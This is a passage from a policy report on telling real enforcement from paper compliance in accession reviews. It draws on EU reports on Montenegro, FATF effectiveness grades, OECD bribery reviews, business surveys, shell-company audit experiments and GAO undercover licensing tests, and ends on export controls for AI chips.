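Montenegro's average rose by about half a step in one year. A parliament can pass dozens of laws in that time and a ministry can appoint staff, but courts and inspectors rarely change as quickly. Much of the rise therefore probably reflects new laws and institutions, unless the Commission was belatedly crediting improvements from earlier years.

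Since 2024 the Commission has also covered Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia in its annual Rule of Law Report on the member states (European Western Balkans, *Key findings*, 2026). This makes it easier to compare a candidate with existing members. It should also allow the Commission to review a country in the same format before and after it joins, which would help to show whether anything deteriorates after accession.

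### Montenegro's sprint

By the time the auditors finished in 2021, Montenegro had been negotiating for nine years and had provisionally closed three chapters. In June 2024 the member states agreed that Montenegro had met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law, which allowed it to close more. By 19 November 2026 it had closed 25 of 33 chapters, nine of them since Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The latest two covered taxation and the management of EU regional funds.

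In June 2026 the Commission circulated an informal paper on the rule of law in Montenegro. Bojanić (2026) reported in *Brisel traži imenovanja i pravosnažne presude* ("Brussels seeks appointments and final judgments") that the paper found progress on the final benchmarks for both rule-of-law chapters. Its main criticism, according to Portal Analitika's *Non-pejper EK o vladavini prava u Crnoj Gori*, was that the country needed a stronger record of final judgments in organised crime and money-laundering cases.

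Earlier governments had failed in these areas. Jaćimović's *RESILIO ACCESS Country Report Montenegro* describes how Montenegro set up a special prosecutor's office and an anti-corruption agency that achieved little in high-level cases, and calls the approach "mimicry of reforms". That description mainly concerns the decades before 2020, when one party held power continuously. Later governments have to show that the same institutions now work, which the number of closed negotiating chapters can't establish.

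Closing a chapter is provisional, because nothing is final until the two sides agree on everything, and the Commission continues to monitor closed chapters. According to *Złapać ostatni pociąg. Czarnogóra na drodze do członkostwa w UE* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, Montenegro plans to finish talks in 2026 and join by the end of 2028. If it keeps to that timetable, the Commission would have about two more years to see whether cases end in final judgments. It could use that time to test practice thoroughly, provided that member states were prepared to delay entry over what it found.

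Montenegro's accession timetable also depends on matters that have little to do with its courts. The New Union Post's *Croatia's 8 points derail Montenegro’s EU accession timeline* (2026) reported that eight Croatian demands upset the schedule in October, and that Croatia's prime minister took credit for removing two passages from the EU leaders' conclusions. By late November the talks were slightly behind the Commission's plan, according to the same outlet's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026). Such delays make the promise of membership less credible, regardless of what a candidate does about corruption.

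### One-year roadmaps

Alongside its reports in November 2026, the Commission proposed one-year "indicative roadmaps" for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, the four candidates it considers most advanced. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) summarises the Commission's findings on each. Albania had met its interim benchmarks on the rule of law, which allowed it to close four chapters. Moldova and Ukraine had each opened four clusters and met the conditions for opening the rest.

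Most of these findings concern stages of the talks or the alignment of laws, but the Commission's judgement that Ukraine's specialised anti-corruption institutions were operating "overall independently and effectively" concerns practice. That judgement is more useful to a reviewer than the number of clusters Ukraine has opened, though it needs supporting evidence from case files.

A year is long enough to pass a law or fill a vacant court post, but usually too short to take a corruption case from complaint to final judgment. A one-year plan may therefore push governments towards reforms they can finish on paper. The Commission could counter this by including practical tasks that can be finished within a year. For example, it might ask prosecutors to decide on every complaint more than two years old and explain any they reject, or ask a court to hold hearings on schedule in its ten most delayed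 corruption trials.

The same question arises where the EU pays for reforms directly. Since 2024, its Reform and Growth Facility for the Western Balkans has released money when governments complete steps they agreed with the Commission. If a step is the adoption of a law, the government is paid for adopting it, whether or not officials apply it. An auditor would need to sort the steps into laws, institutions and results, add up the money paid for each, and check a sample a year later to see whether officials were still applying the reforms.

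In late October 2026, member states also began discussing post-accession safeguard clauses for new accession treaties, especially Montenegro's, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) and the site's related coverage. The 2004 entrants' treaty contained a safeguard clause for the internal market that expired after three years. The Commission took more than sixteen years to finish monitoring Bulgaria and Romania after they joined. A three-year clause on the rule of law could easily expire before a court gave final judgment in the first big corruption case opened after accession.

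## Peer evaluations that grade results separately from laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), unlike the Commission, has graded law and practice separately since 2013. FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and its members review each other. Before 2013, its assessors gave one grade for each rule, which included any judgement about practice. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, a guide to the process, explains that reviews used to focus mainly on laws, until experience showed that having laws was not enough.

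### How FATF grades a country

Assessors grade technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws, powers and procedures that FATF's 40 recommendations require. For example, one recommendation covers the crime of money laundering, and another covers the records banks must keep. Assessors also grade effectiveness against 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers and confiscate criminal money.

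| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

FATF counts the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory. "Moderate" effectiveness is therefore worse than it sounds.

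A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF's president appoints the assessors from a pool of trained national experts, and the assessed country has no say. The country submits its laws, and the team spends about four months checking them against the recommendations. The team then decides what to focus on during its visit, based on the country's main crimes, financial sector and the state of its institutions.

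The country has to supply evidence before, during and after the visit that its measures work. In the invented state with two licensing officers, three years with no refusals or investigations would not prove that enforcement had failed. But because FATF's approach puts the burden of proof on the country, an assessor using it could still give a low grade unless the ministry showed that there had been nothing to refuse or investigate. The ministry would need records of applications and shipments to show this.

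In its assessment manual, FATF (2024) instructs assessors to start from the country's own analysis of its money-laundering risks, but not to accept it uncritically, and to consult other credible sources, preferably several. Assessors also give more weight to the parts of the economy where the risks are greatest. In a country with a huge property market and three small casinos, for example, supervision of the property market should affect the grade more than inspections of the casinos.

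The assessed country can comment on the draft report and meet the assessors to argue about it, and independent reviewers also read it. The assessors alone decide which grades to propose to the plenary, a meeting of all members held three times a year. The plenary can overrule a proposed grade only by a consensus, which need not include the assessed country.

### A low grade for hidden company owners

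Immediate Outcome 5 grades how well a country prevents criminals from misusing shell companies and trusts, and whether its authorities can find out who really owns or controls them. Assessors ask how well officials understand how criminals use companies, whether police can quickly get accurate and current ownership information, and whether anyone punishes companies that withhold it or lie.

The United States received a low grade on this outcome in the evaluation that FATF published on 1 December 2026, as it had in 2016. Pycraft (2026) sets out the assessors' reasons in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. The US had planned to make about 32 million companies report their owners to the Treasury, but then exempted domestic companies and American owners. That left an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year to report, and nobody checked their reports. The registries run by individual US states generally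 did not collect ownership information. Investigators could still identify owners in complex cases, but the information was scattered and they could not get it in time to look for suspicious companies systematically.

The assessors graded the US rules on company ownership as partially compliant, which means moderate shortcomings, and found that the results needed fundamental improvement. This isn't paper compliance, because the law itself has a large gap. Under paper compliance, a law might require every company to register its owners, and earn full marks, while half the companies registered a cousin or a lawyer instead of the real owner and no official ever checked. Assessors need both grades to distinguish these cases.

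### The gap in 120 jurisdictions

FATF (2022) compared the two kinds of grade in its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, which covers the 120 jurisdictions it and its regional partner bodies had evaluated since 2013.

| | Satisfactory on laws | Satisfactory on results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other jurisdictions | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

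The report's summary describes the 76 per cent as a share of countries, but a note to its chart describes both figures as averages of grades. If the note is right, the average jurisdiction did well on about 30 of the 40 recommendations and on two or three of the 11 outcomes. It would then be wrong to say that a fifth of countries had effective systems.

The gap between laws and results was especially wide for company ownership, where 52 per cent of jurisdictions had adequate laws but only 9 per cent were effective. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed an assessment of their money-laundering risks in the year before the assessors visited, which left little time to act on it. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

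Part of the overall gap comes from how FATF combined the data. It updated the grades for laws from later follow-up reports where it could, but took the grades for results from the original evaluations. A country that fixed its statutes and began prosecuting launderers two years after the visit got credit only for the statutes.

When the assessors visited, 51 per cent of jurisdictions had satisfactory rules under the recommendation on assessing risk, and after follow-up 75 per cent did. About 34 per cent had satisfactory results on the matching outcome, so the gap was 17 points at the time of the visits and 41 points in the updated figures. Among FATF's own members, results were ahead of the law at the time of the visits, with 83 per cent having satisfactory results and 76 per cent satisfactory rules. Risk assessment may be unusual, because so many countries were doing it for the first time.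 Still, comparing 76 per cent with 21 per cent probably overstates how far practice lagged behind law when the assessors visited.

### The new round

FATF began another round of evaluations in 2024. FATF's (2026) ratings table, updated in May, gives grades for seven countries, and Pycraft reports the totals for the United States.

| Country | Satisfactory on laws (of 40) | Satisfactory on results (of 11) |
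|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| United States | 30 | 9 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Austria and Latvia did equally well on laws, but Latvia achieved more than three times as many outcomes. Malaysia had satisfactory grades on every recommendation and still fell short on five outcomes, while the US had the weakest laws and the second-best results. Across all eight countries, the correlation between grades for laws and grades for results is almost exactly zero. It rises to about 0.4 without the US, so the sample is too small to establish that laws don't matter, but it does show that a reviewer who read only the laws could rank the countries badly wrong.

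A country can also get good results from imperfect rules. Latvia received the highest grade for preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, although its rules on trusts were partially compliant.

The first seven countries had satisfactory grades on 56 per cent of outcomes, compared with 21 per cent in the 2022 study. This is weak evidence of improvement because five of the seven are FATF members, which did better than other countries in the previous round too, and because FATF has since reorganised some of the outcomes.

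Serbia's grades are a useful check on the EU's reviews. Its results in prosecuting money laundering and confiscating criminal money were satisfactory, while Austria's and Belgium's were not. The EU's auditors had found judges in Serbia who asked to be excused from cases involving local politicians. These findings could both be true, since a prosecutor can pursue drug money competently without pursuing local politicians. An admitting body concerned about how the justice system treats politicians would have to assess that separately.

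### Becoming a member of FATF

Most states cannot join FATF however well they enforce its rules, because FATF expects members to be strategically important, with a large effect on the global financial system. Members generally have large economies and important banking sectors. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, also gives strategic importance as the criterion for joining. Other states belong to one of nine regional bodies, which evaluate their members by the same method.

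To join FATF, a state that is important enough must commit itself politically to the group's standards, take part as an observer, and undergo an evaluation that covers effectiveness. Indonesia, the most recent state to join, became an observer in 2018, and assessors visited it in 2022. They found a sound legal framework, but wanted Indonesia to recover more criminal assets, supervise firms according to risk, and impose penalties that deterred offenders. The plenary adopted their report in February 2023, and FATF admitted Indonesia that October.

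FATF's members could read an outside team's findings on practice before they admitted Indonesia. This was an advantage over the EU's treatment of Slovenia and Slovakia, which passed their anti-discrimination acts around the time they joined. But eight months is a short time for courts and supervisors to show that they have changed their habits, so the members must have relied partly on what Indonesia had promised or begun.

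FATF membership depends on more than a country's grades on money laundering. FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The OECD's phases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, separates law from practice by reviewing them at different times. Parties to its 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials examine each other through the Working Group on Bribery. In Phase 1, examiners assess whether a country's law meets the convention. In Phase 2, they visit the country to assess how its authorities apply that law. Phase 3, which began in 2010, focuses on enforcement and on recommendations the country has not carried out. Examiners tailor Phase 4, which began in 2016, to each country, with particular attention to how it detects bribery, pursues cases and holds companies liable.

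The examiners write findings and recommendations but don't give grades as FATF does. This makes countries harder to compare, but it also means governments have no overall score to advertise. According to Pycraft, after the plenary adopted the US evaluation, the US Treasury headlined its press release with FATF's recognition of the American system's effectiveness. The evaluation also contained two low grades.

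Many parties to the convention, like the invented state, went years without a single conviction, which could mean that their companies paid no bribes or that nobody investigated. The Working Group's staff keep a list of press reports of alleged bribery, and examiners ask what the authorities did about each allegation. The list misses bribes that no journalist hears about, but it does not depend on the government under review. A body reviewing export controls could keep a similar list of reported smuggling.

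The reviews have also put pressure on Britain, a rich and powerful member. In 2006, Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia. The Working Group sent examiners back and in 2008 published a severe report on Britain's failure to modernise its bribery law. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The Working Group deserves only part of the credit, because there was also domestic pressure for reform.

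The OECD's order has a weakness for an admitting body, because examiners review a new party's laws first, in Phase 1, and usually reach enforcement only after it has joined. FATF assesses laws and practice in one evaluation, but this can mean judging practice under very new laws.

### Does "effectiveness" mean results?

The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2018 that FATF's outcomes often measure activity and outputs instead of effects on crime. The official definitions partly support this. Three of the 11 outcomes are about preventing criminals, terrorists or weapons traffickers from doing something. The other eight mainly describe what officials and firms do, such as sharing information, supervising banks, prosecuting launderers and confiscating money. None requires an estimate of whether the amount of laundered money has fallen.

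A country could therefore double its prosecutions and earn a better grade while launderers moved just as much money as before. FATF reported in 2022 that authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of the proceeds of crime. Much of the evidence also comes from the country under review, which can choose its best cases and may be the only party with the figures. FATF requires assessors to look for other sources, but there may be none for something like the quality of a bank inspection. Researchers have tested one part of the system independently by posing as customers of firms that set up companies.

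Pol's criticism matters less when reviewers are looking for paper compliance. They need to know whether inspectors and prosecutors are doing their jobs, and outputs are good evidence of that if someone has checked them. Outputs mislead reviewers who treat them as proof that the harm has fallen, which is the last row of the table at the start of this report.

### Bargaining over grades

Another objection is that governments bargain over their grades, and they certainly have reason to. Under the previous round's rules, one way a country could come under closer scrutiny, and possibly receive a public warning, was to have low or moderate grades on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low. Belgium's nine moderate grades in the new round would not have met that test, but they would have if two had been low. A government in that position would fight hard over the difference between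 "moderate" and "low", which nobody can measure exactly.

The consensus rule stops a majority from overriding the assessors' grades to help a friendly country, but it also lets a single member block the correction of a mistake. It does not prevent earlier bargaining, when the country comments on the draft and meets the assessors. The assessors may also be lenient because their own governments will face evaluations. FATF could let outsiders judge how serious the problem is by publishing the first-draft grades beside the final ones.

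### Poor countries and a universal standard

In the 2022 study, countries outside FATF did almost as well as members on laws but only a third as well on results. Many of them are poor, and a poor state can copy a statute more easily than it can train financial investigators. Some governments may also not have wanted to investigate, and a small country may have had few complicated cases to show the assessors, which makes it harder to prove that its system works.

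Rich countries can lack means too. According to a summary by AMLP Forum, a website on money-laundering controls, the evaluation of Belgium found that a shortage of resources limited investigations and prosecutions. Belgium could presumably afford more investigators if it made them a priority, so the same grade may reflect a very different problem in a country that can't.

FATF applies the same standard to every country. Its manual says that an unfavourable context, such as weak courts, may explain poor results but does not excuse them, and that assessors should identify such causes in their reports. A country's obligations still depend on its risks, so FATF does not expect a small farming economy to supervise its banks as Singapore does.

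It seems right to grade all countries by a single standard. Launderers can use a badly supervised bank whether its supervisor is corrupt or has no staff, and other countries need to know about it. Fairness matters more in deciding how to respond to a poor grade. A public warning may push an unwilling government to act, but it does little for a government that has no investigators, and it may make foreign banks reluctant to deal with the country.

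In 2024, FATF decided that the least developed countries would normally not go through the process that leads to public listing unless they posed a significant risk. Countries in the new round of evaluations get a list of the most important actions to complete within three years, and FATF plans to evaluate them more often. At its June 2026 plenary, FATF (2026) welcomed Jamaica and Nigeria as continuing guests and gave observer status to a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies. Guests and observers can take part in discussions, but members make the decisions.

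Three years may be enough to hire and train a few dozen supervisors, but probably not to repair a court system. An admitting body could hold every candidate to the same standard and vary the help and time it offers. A willing state with too few inspectors could get money, training and a date for a second visit, and could take part in the less sensitive work in the meantime. Lowering the standard would let the state join sooner, but the other members would then depend on controls they knew did not work.

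## Business surveys and covert tests of how rules are applied

Reviewers can ask firms how officials treated them, or pose as customers and record what happens. Either method lets reviewers rely less on a government's own evidence than FATF's assessors do.

### What lawyers estimated and what firms reported

Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. In each country, up to four lawyers or accountants estimated how long an imaginary standard firm in the largest city would take to follow the rules as written. The Bank also runs the Enterprise Surveys, in which managers of real firms say how long the same procedures took them.

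Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the lawyers' estimates with firms' reports on operating licences, construction permits and imports, and found the estimates a poor guide to what firms reported. The table gives three examples. The medians come from a summary of the article by the think tank LIRNEasia (2015), and the Indian figures come from Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), *Doing business in a deals world*. The Ecuadorian figures come from an earlier version of the research, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (2010).

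| Procedure | Estimate from the rules | What firms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit, median | 177 days | 30 days |
| Construction permit, India, 2014 | About 180 days | 33 days on average, ranging from 1 to 365 |
| Operating licence, Ecuador | 65 days | 1 day at the 10th percentile, 60 days at the 90th |

The 2010 paper also tested whether longer official procedures meant longer waits. The predicted wait for a fast firm (at the 25th percentile) was only 2.7 days longer in a country where the rules implied 601 days for a construction permit than in one where they implied 77. For a slow firm (at the 90th percentile), it was 130 days longer. In countries with more than one survey, firms' waits were as likely as not to increase when reforms cut the official time.

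Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that in a weakly governed country, strict rules serve more as an opening for "deals" than as rules. How long a firm waits then depends on whom its owner knows, whether it pays a bribe, and whether it hires a fixer. In surveys of African firms, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010, *Deals Versus Rules*) found that the gap between the law and what firms experienced was wider where the formal burden was heavier. Firms that avoided the official process often paid to do so.

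Kar and colleagues extended this work using 136 national surveys. In weak states, a larger share of firms got their permits within 15 days where the rules were stricter, which suggests that officials were skipping the procedure. This is only a correlation, but it should worry an admitting body that plans to respond to weak enforcement with a stricter model law.

### What a survey of firms can miss

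A quick permit may come from an efficient office or a corrupt one. Kar and colleagues found mostly quick permits in both Malaysia and Sudan. Slower permits are just as ambiguous. Ideas for India's *Doing Business in India* reports that firms' average wait for a construction permit rose from 31 to 52 days in about three years, but warns against assuming that conditions had worsened. Officials may have become less efficient, or they may have started checking applications properly.

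The surveys also record waiting times only for firms that got a permit, so they leave out firms that gave up or built without one. The lawyers' imaginary firm may also differ from the real ones in size, sector or location. Such differences probably don't explain most of the gap in India, since Ideas for India restricted its comparison to manufacturers and the lawyers' estimate was still around 190 days.

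The biggest limit of business surveys is that firms have no reason to admit breaking the rules. A manager will readily complain about a slow ministry but is unlikely to mention a shipment that went out without a licence. In the invented state with two licensing officers, a reviewer could still ask exporters how long their licences took, whether an officer asked who the buyer was, and whether an inspector had ever visited. If 200 exporters all said that nobody had asked about the buyer, the reviewer would have good evidence that the officers were approving applications without reading them.

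### From Doing Business to B-READY

Governments cared a great deal about their *Doing Business* rank. India rose from 130th to 100th in a year, and the World Bank credited the country's reforms. Kar and colleagues cite a recalculation with a consistent method, in which India rose much less. The Bank ended the publication in September 2021, after outside investigators concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership.

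An external panel that reviewed *Doing Business* for the World Bank that year thought the individual indicators were worth publishing, but objected to combining them into country rankings because rankings invite outside interference and conflicts of interest. Joining an international body usually matters more to a government than a higher ranking, so the people who collect data for an accession review are likely to face at least as much pressure.

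The successor, B-READY, gives separate scores for the regulatory framework, public services and operational efficiency. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, experts supply the information for the first two, while the third uses the Enterprise Surveys. The latest edition found for this report, the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), came out on 29 December 2025 and covers 101 economies.

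On average, economies scored 10 per cent lower on efficiency than on rules, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. The scores measure different things and depend on how the World Bank sets each scale, so the gap doesn't mean that officials ignore a tenth of the rules. Comparing a country's rank on each score is more useful. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Ease of doing business* reports that the Philippines was in the top quarter for rules, near the middle for public services and in the bottom fifth for efficiency. A reviewer who saw that pattern in a candidate would know to spend little time on the statutes.

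The ordering also varies by subject. In the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data*, public services lagged far behind both rules and efficiency on property, construction and environmental permits. Firms apparently got through these processes faster than the quality of the services would suggest, which could be a good sign or could again be the result of deals.

The 2025 edition is interim. According to Caspian Post's *World Bank Reviews Tajikistan’s Business Climate*, it drew on nearly 5,000 local experts and 58,000 companies, and a full version for 164 economies was due in 2026. The World Bank reported in October 2026 that the firm surveys for the full version were complete.

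### Asking firms to break the rule

Since firms won't report their own violations, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman invited firms to break FATF's rule on company ownership. To trace the owner of a shell company, which has no business of its own, the authorities usually need the firm that set it up to have kept proof of the customer's identity.

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) describes 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 of these company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of these firms, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other rich OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in other developing countries. The researchers ran most of the American enquiries as a separate experiment.

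Every email came from an invented consultant who wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the business confidential, and who asked which identity documents the firm required. The researchers then varied the emails at random:

- In the baseline version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway.
- The corruption version came from a country with a reputation for corruption, and the consultant worked in government procurement.
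- The terrorism version came from a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Two people coded each reply separately. They counted a firm as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document.

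The firms fell short of the standard in 48 per cent of their replies, and asked for no identification at all in 22 per cent. The counts in a later paper, Findley, Gullo and colleagues' *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), imply that only about a quarter of replies asked for proper identification. About another quarter asked for something weaker, and 27 per cent refused the business.

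Firms in tax havens were much less likely than firms in rich countries to offer an untraceable company. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one such offer, 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later article by Allred, Findley and colleagues from the same project, also found that firms in OECD countries were less compliant than those in developing countries.

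The 2012 report infers that rich countries were unwilling to enforce the rule, since poorer ones managed it. That is reasonable, but the United States had promoted the international rule without licensing or regulating the firms that were supposed to apply it, so this was not paper compliance in the usual sense. American firms asked for no identification in 41.5 per cent of their replies, and only ten replies in the whole American experiment met the full standard. A reviewer could have found much of this gap by reading the law, but would have needed a test to find out that firms in Jersey and the Cayman Islands really did ask for passports.

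### Did obvious risks make firms more careful?

The table gives the main results for the international experiment, as shares of all enquiries.

| Version of the email | Enquiries | No identification required | Certified identification required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
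| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Reminding firms of the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. In the American experiment, though, mentioning the tax authority cut the share of firms requiring no identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Firms may have taken the tax authority more seriously because it could audit them.

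Findley and colleagues find it particularly worrying that fewer firms demanded certified documents from the customer who looked corrupt. Most of that drop came from firms that didn't reply. Among those that did, 33 per cent asked the apparently corrupt customer for certified documents, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline customer. The firms seem to have been indifferent to corruption risk, which is itself a problem, but they were not noticeably more lenient with the customer who looked corrupt. When the customer offered to pay extra, fewer firms asked for certified documents, but no more of them offered to skip identification entirely.

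A failure to reply is hard to interpret in any test like this. When the researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never replied, more than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most of the silence was not caution. Some of it must have been, because the terrorism version got fewer replies than the baseline and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Small samples and changing rules

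Country results are much less certain than the global ones. In eight of the countries with at least 25 enquiries, including Denmark and Israel, no firm offered to skip identification. But a country whose firms did so at the international average rate of 8.4 per cent would still have about an 11 per cent chance of recording no such offers in 25 independent enquiries, so that result doesn't justify giving a candidate full marks.

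The 2022 paper compared firms' behaviour with an index of financial secrecy laws. The laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour among the 22 jurisdictions with enough replies, though this is a closer link than the one between FATF's two grades in its new round of evaluations.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. The share of enquiries that led to an offer without identification rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and the share meeting the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The pool of firms had changed, so these differences may not reflect a real decline in compliance, but they suggest that it did not improve much.

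The test also did not measure the decade's main reform, the public registers that Britain and the EU had introduced, where companies must name their real owners. The researchers counted only requests for identity documents, so the registers could have helped investigators without changing the results. Findley and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also point out that nobody verified the entries, which in the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

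### Undercover tests by the US Government Accountability Office

The experiment with shell companies tested private firms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested both the officials who issue licences and the sellers who must check those licences.

The goods were radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use but that a terrorist could put in a dirty bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers. It also lets US states license them once they have shown that their programmes protect the public and are compatible with its own. This approval process resembles a small accession review.

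| Test published | What GAO tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Whether the NRC had fixed weaknesses in licensing that GAO reported in 2003 | Investigators got a licence and agreements to buy a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Whether later reforms by the NRC and the states worked | One licence from three attempts, then orders for up to twice the permitted amount |
| 2022 | Whether checks on buyers' licences would stop an illegitimate purchase | Two sellers shipped the material |

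GAO ran the 2007 test because a congressional subcommittee wanted to know whether the NRC's response to the earlier criticism was adequate. The NRC had issued new guidance to its licence examiners, which someone reviewing documents would have counted as progress. GAO returned to the subject in 2016 and 2022. Federal Times' *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* reports that the 2022 result led a member of Congress to call for an overhaul of licensing.

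The NRC's Duncan White stressed in a 2016 reply that GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts. One success proves that a dangerous purchase was possible, but three attempts show almost nothing about how often it would work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Repeating the tests was more informative, because each round showed whether reforms since the last one had fixed the weakness.

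### How many tests a review would need

An accession review would need enough tests to distinguish a careless office from one that made a rare mistake. Suppose officials wrongly approve 5 per cent of test applications in a state that applies its law, and half in a state that complies only on paper. A reviewer submits five applications that any competent officer should refuse, and fails the state if officials approve two or more. This test would fail about 2 per cent of states that apply their law and 81 per cent of those that comply only on paper.

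In the incentives formula, q − f would be 0.79, just above the 0.75 needed to make applying the law the better choice for a state even where the promise of membership is doubtful. These error rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the paper complier's officials wrongly approve only 20 per cent of applications, five tests would catch about a quarter of such states. If the reviewer instead ran twenty tests and failed any state with more than two wrong approvals, it would catch 79 per cent of them and wrongly fail 8 per cent of honest states.

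Some of the applications should be legitimate. An office that has heard about the tests could otherwise pass by refusing everybody.

Covert tests cannot show why an office failed, and they provide little evidence about cases the testers didn't imitate. An officer who correctly refuses an unknown applicant may still approve anything from a close relative of the president, and no outsider can convincingly pose as one.

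### Consent and ethics

GAO was testing its own country's agencies on behalf of its own legislature, whereas an accession body would be testing those of another state. International law generally forbids one state's officials to exercise their powers on another's territory without consent, and a false licence application is probably a crime under the candidate's own law. If the police arrested an uninvited tester, the candidate could plausibly treat the matter as espionage.

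Findley and colleagues bought no companies and signed nothing, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been an offence. This weakened the evidence a little, since a firm that promised not to ask for a passport might still have asked for one before taking the money.

The ethics board at the researchers' university approved the deception. The researchers argued that no other method would get honest answers, that the benefits were large, and that each reply took a firm only three to five minutes. At that rate, the firms spent about 140 to 230 hours on roughly 2,800 replies. The researchers also destroyed the information that identified individual firms, so that nobody could punish those firms.

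That defence seems adequate for emails to businesses, but the choice of risk signals is more troubling. A firm that turned away every Lebanese customer who worked with Muslim charities would have done well in the terrorism version, although nearly all such customers are harmless. An admitting body that used similar tests could push officials towards discrimination. It would do better to signal risk through the transaction, for example with a buyer that has no plausible use for the goods. Offering officials money raises another problem, because it tests whether they can be tempted rather than how they usually behave.

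The best option for an accession review is probably to test with the host government's consent but without warning the offices being tested. The NRC's experience suggests that such tests can be kept secret. GAO ran its second set of tests in the first half of 2015 and told the NRC's staff that October, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The third investigation began in 2020, and the NRC heard about it in March 2022.

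A candidate could agree in writing to an unspecified number of tests over, say, two years. The agreement would need to protect testers from prosecution and name one or two officials who could vouch for them if the police intervened. It should also require testers to stop once an office had approved an application, so that nothing dangerous changed hands. The admitting body would choose the offices and dates and keep them secret.

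A minister who has agreed to the tests can still tell every office to be careful for two years. If the offices do so, some of the benefit is real, although it may not last. Reviewers could look for a sudden jump in refusals when the agreement took effect and reserve the right to test again after admission.

The officials being tested have not consented, and their government may look for someone to blame. Reporting results by office instead of by name would help protect them in a large ministry, but not in an office with two licensing officers. The agreement could bar the government from disciplining staff solely for failing a test.

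A candidate may also refuse to allow covert tests. Refusal would not prove that it fails to apply its laws, because its constitution may not allow anyone to promise immunity, or its parliament may object on principle to foreign undercover work. That objection would be harder to answer if existing members exempted themselves from the tests. In the shell company experiment, some of the worst results came from countries that had helped to write the rule.

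## Testing whether export controls on AI chips are enforced

Two published comparisons cover the export controls of nearly every state, but a body admitting new members would learn little from either about whether officials enforce controls on AI chips.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction, and the goods needed to make them, away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A Security Council committee keeps a table, or matrix, of each country's measures, including its export controls. According to the United Nations' *1540 Matrices*, experts fill in the tables mainly from the states' own reports, supplemented by other official government information. They then send the tables to the committee for approval.

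The invented state's copied law would be enough for it to do well in such a table. The committee has also described progress by counting laws. It noted that 32 states had reported laws on the production of nuclear materials in 2006, and more than 120 by 2011 (United Nations, 2011). Some of the added states may have passed new laws, while others may only have begun reporting old ones. The committee uses the matrices to arrange technical help and to discuss implementation with governments, so it would be unfair to judge them as audits. They also concern weapons of mass destruction, so a state could fill in every row without controlling AI chips.

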